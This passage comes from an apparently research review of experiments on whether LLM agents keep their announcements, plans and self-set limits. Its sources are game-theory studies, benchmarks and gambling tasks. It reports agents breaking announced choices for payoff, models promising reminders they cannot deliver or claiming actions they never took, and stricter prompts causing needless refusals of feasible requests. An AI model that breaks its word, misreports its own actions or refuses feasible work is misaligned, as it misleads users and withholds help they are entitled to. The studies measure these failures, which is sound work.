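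These games involve some ambiguity, because the payoffs are known but the chance that another player will keep its word is not. The payoffs in the El Farol game show that the Llama agents went to the bar only once in 1,000 choices, although they nearly always announced that they would go. Staying home has the better worst case, so a maxmin agent would stay home, but so would an agent that expected a crowd. If the other four were scripted players who each went with a known 20% chance, going would be worth $7.29 on average. If a model still stayed home, unknown odds would not be the reason.

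Announcements can become more reliable without any change in what the agents do. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Their payoffs show that they almost always ordered the expensive dish, so they had mainly stopped announcing the cheap one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 became less reliable, breaking 10% of its announcements in the first round and 33% in the last. An agent's record of keeping its announcements in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability in another.

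An agent that believes other agents' announcements can earn far less than they do. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it earned an average of $0.02 a round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not.

### Announcements the agent did not choose

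*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, used the same six games but assigned the announcements rather than letting the models choose them. Each of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, was told what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then chose an action in a single round. This gave every model the same opportunities to gain by breaking its announcements, and separated its willingness to do so from its skill in deciding what to announce.

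The models deviated from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The scenarios cover every possible announcement, so a model that ignored its announcement and always took the same action would deviate half the time in a game with two actions and five-sixths of the time in a game with six. If the six games counted equally, it would deviate in two-thirds of scenarios. The announcements may therefore have had some influence on the models.

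The design can show whether an announcement on the record constrains what a model does next, but not whether a model keeps its own plans, because the model had no plan and may not have treated the words as its own. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own as well. But a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep. In one of the repeated games, where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements.

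The models' written reasoning shows little sign of deliberate deceit. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations on a five-level scale, from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic thinking about breaking it. When they broke their announcements, most of the models usually didn't acknowledge it. They may have looked for the best payoff and ignored the announcement, although written reasoning can leave out things that affected the choice.

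### Promises an agent cannot keep

Some plans fail because nothing in the agent's setup could carry them out. A chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow morning will not run tomorrow unless the user writes again or a scheduler starts it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested models on 293 requests of this kind, such as requests to remind the user to pay the rent or to report when a software test finishes.

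Without tools or information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged the responses. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, so these rates may differ from those in ordinary use.

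Telling the small models when they would run and what they could remember cut their failures on impossible requests nearly in half, but had no effect when they had a scheduler. A model with a scheduler can promise a reminder and still never create it, and all five models sometimes made promises they could have kept but didn't call the tool they needed. Stricter instructions removed most of the failures, but also made the models refuse more requests they could have fulfilled. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones removed more failures with fewer needless refusals.

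An observer can detect this kind of inability when the agent makes the promise, by checking whether its tools allow it to do what it promised. For example, if nothing will start the shop agent on Thursday, it can't carry out its plan for that day, whichever courier it prefers.

Agents may have the right tools but lack the skill to use them. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models tasks with exact but hidden rules, so that a program could check every step. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it only had to write a complete plan, but no setup solved more than 40% when agents had to act step by step.

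The tasks were no harder for the acting agents, which could have looked up the task description, written the same kind of plan and carried it out. Most failed runs ended when an agent tried something that the current situation didn't allow, and agents changed the situation far more often than they inspected it. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. The acting agents didn't have to declare a plan, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents fail to carry out the plans they announce. But it shows that a model can be much worse at acting than at planning, which would create a gap between its plans and its actions even if its preferences didn't change.

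### Declared plans in long tasks

Many agents write a plan and then work through it with tools. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely three open-weight models followed such plans. The tasks came from benchmarks of chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), errands on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). The model chose one of four kinds of plan, wrote it out, and then acted one step at a time. The plan stayed in its context, but nothing forced the model to follow it.

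A program then compared the plan with the actions:

1. It removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action.
2. It matched each remaining step to an action with the same purpose and target.
3. It counted the plan's structure as kept only if every step had a match in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

A plan counts as broken if even one step is missing. The program does not check whether the actions worked. Its results are also rough, because people find the same judgement difficult. Two people who assessed 100 of the household runs agreed on 71%, a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

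The ranges below cover the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans kept | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out the lowest result, 12% for Gemma 4 on software repairs. They attribute the higher WebArena rates to shorter plans. However, their detailed figures show that WebArena plans were roughly the usual length, and that at every length from four steps up, each model kept more of its plans on WebArena than on the other benchmarks.

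Longer plans would fail more often even if agents were equally careful at every step. If each step has an 80% chance of a match in the right order, an agent keeps 33% of its five-step plans and 11% of its ten-step plans. The drop in kept plans on ALFWorld is steeper. One reason may be that agents could take only 24 actions, so an agent that spent many of them searching for an object could run out before finishing a long plan.

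An agent that skips a step in its plan may still be pursuing the same goal, so the skipped step is not evidence of a changed preference. In one household task, a model planned to put a pillow on the sofa, look for a second pillow and then fetch it. It found both pillows on the same armchair, so it no longer needed the second search. An agent may also skip a step because it loses track of a long plan or can't perform the action. To show a changed preference, an experimenter would have to give the agent a choice between outcomes and find that it picked a different one from the one it had planned, even though both were still available and it had learned nothing relevant since planning.

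Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforced the structure of each kind of plan. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Benchmark | Plan only in context | Fixed plan, enforced without revision | Model's own choice of plan type, enforced | Best single plan type, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 56% | 72% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 37% | 42% | 44% |
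| WebArena | 47% | 37% | 46% | 58% |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The most striking gain, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, came from the best plan type there, "search", rather than from holding the model to the plan it chose. In a search, the model writes several plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best attempt. Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, because search also beat three ordinary runs with the same judge. Enforcing the type of plan the model had chosen raised success to 72%, and some of those plans may also have been searches.

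The column for fixed plans comes closest to showing the effect of sticking to a plan. The success rate rose by eight percentage points on ALFWorld, hardly changed on SWE-bench Verified and fell by ten points on WebArena. Agents on WebArena probably needed to change their plans after seeing what was on a page. An agent that follows its plan more closely is easier to predict, but it may be worse at the task.

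The models' choice of plan type was also only weakly related to the individual task. Randomly reassigning a model's choices among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate.

### Limits that agents set for themselves

A self-imposed limit, such as stopping after winning a certain amount, is a plan to stop when the agent might otherwise continue. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether six models kept to such limits. In each round of one game, a model could stop or choose one of three gambles, each of which lost money on average. Some prompts asked it to set its own target.

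When the prompt asked for a target, models raised their target during play in 48–50% of games, compared with 11–17% when it didn't. For only the targets that models stated outright, the rates were 25–37% and about zero. This second difference is partly automatic, since a model can't raise a stated target if it never stated one. Prompts that asked for a target also nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%.

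A changed preference is a more plausible cause here than in the household tasks. Nobody else depended on the target, so the model had no obvious reason to announce a false one. Winning also doesn't improve the odds of the next gamble, and a plan to stop at $150 already allows for reaching $150. The model behaved like the naive agent, and like the people in Barkan and Busemeyer's experiment who abandoned their plans after a win or a loss. Still, some of the models may have treated the target as an estimate they could revise, not as a promise to stop.

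The same revision could be reasonable when the odds are unknown, because wins and losses are then evidence about the odds. Lee and colleagues also ran a slot-machine game in which half of the prompts omitted the probabilities, but they mostly averaged results across the prompts. Comparing how often models revised their targets with and without the odds would bring this experiment much closer to a test of ambiguity.

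Another slot-machine experiment looked at what happens when a model can't revise its choice. The machine paid three times the stake in 30% of rounds, so each bet lost 10% on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B started with $100 and could stop at any time:

| Who chose the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| the experimenters, at $70 a round | 2% |
| the model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| the model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
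| the model, every round, up to $100 | 80% |

Choosing a stake once, with the experimenter enforcing it, is a simple form of pre-commitment. Under a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose a new stake, it played about 16 rounds. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing the stake after a loss.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rules affected more than the model's self-control. A player who loses $70 out of $100 can't stake another $70, so a high fixed stake can end the game by itself. In a related comparison of fixed and revisable stakes, many fixed-stake games included no bets. Revisable stakes raised the bankruptcy rate in that comparison from 6% to 82% for LLaMA but only from 1% to 15% for Gemma-2-9B. The experiment also didn't measure whether a model would have kept its first stake if it had been free to change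 it. Asking for a stake in advance and then leaving the model free to change it would test that.

### Prompts that ask for commitment

If an agent tends to drop its plans, an instruction to commit to one might help. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B as it answered questions by searching for documents. In some runs, they added an instruction at the third step to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. In others, they added neutral text of the same length, or nothing. The model answered each of 100 questions ten times under each condition.

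They measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Text added | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

Variation was 28% lower with the instruction than with the neutral text, partly because the neutral text increased variation. Compared with adding no text, the instruction reduced variation by 15%, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't make the answers more accurate.

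As with the repeated drone and investment tasks, similar behavior across runs does not show that a model carried out its plans. A model that chose a different strategy in each run and kept to it would look erratic. To measure commitment, Mehta and Datta would have had to record the strategy in each run and check whether the later steps followed it.

The instruction could also make an agent ignore useful evidence. Someone who wanted an agent to keep its bet on black after "not yellow" would still want it to reconsider if it learned that the urn held only five black balls. A good test of a commitment prompt would include both kinds of news and count the prompt as successful only if the agent kept its plan after the first and changed it after the second.
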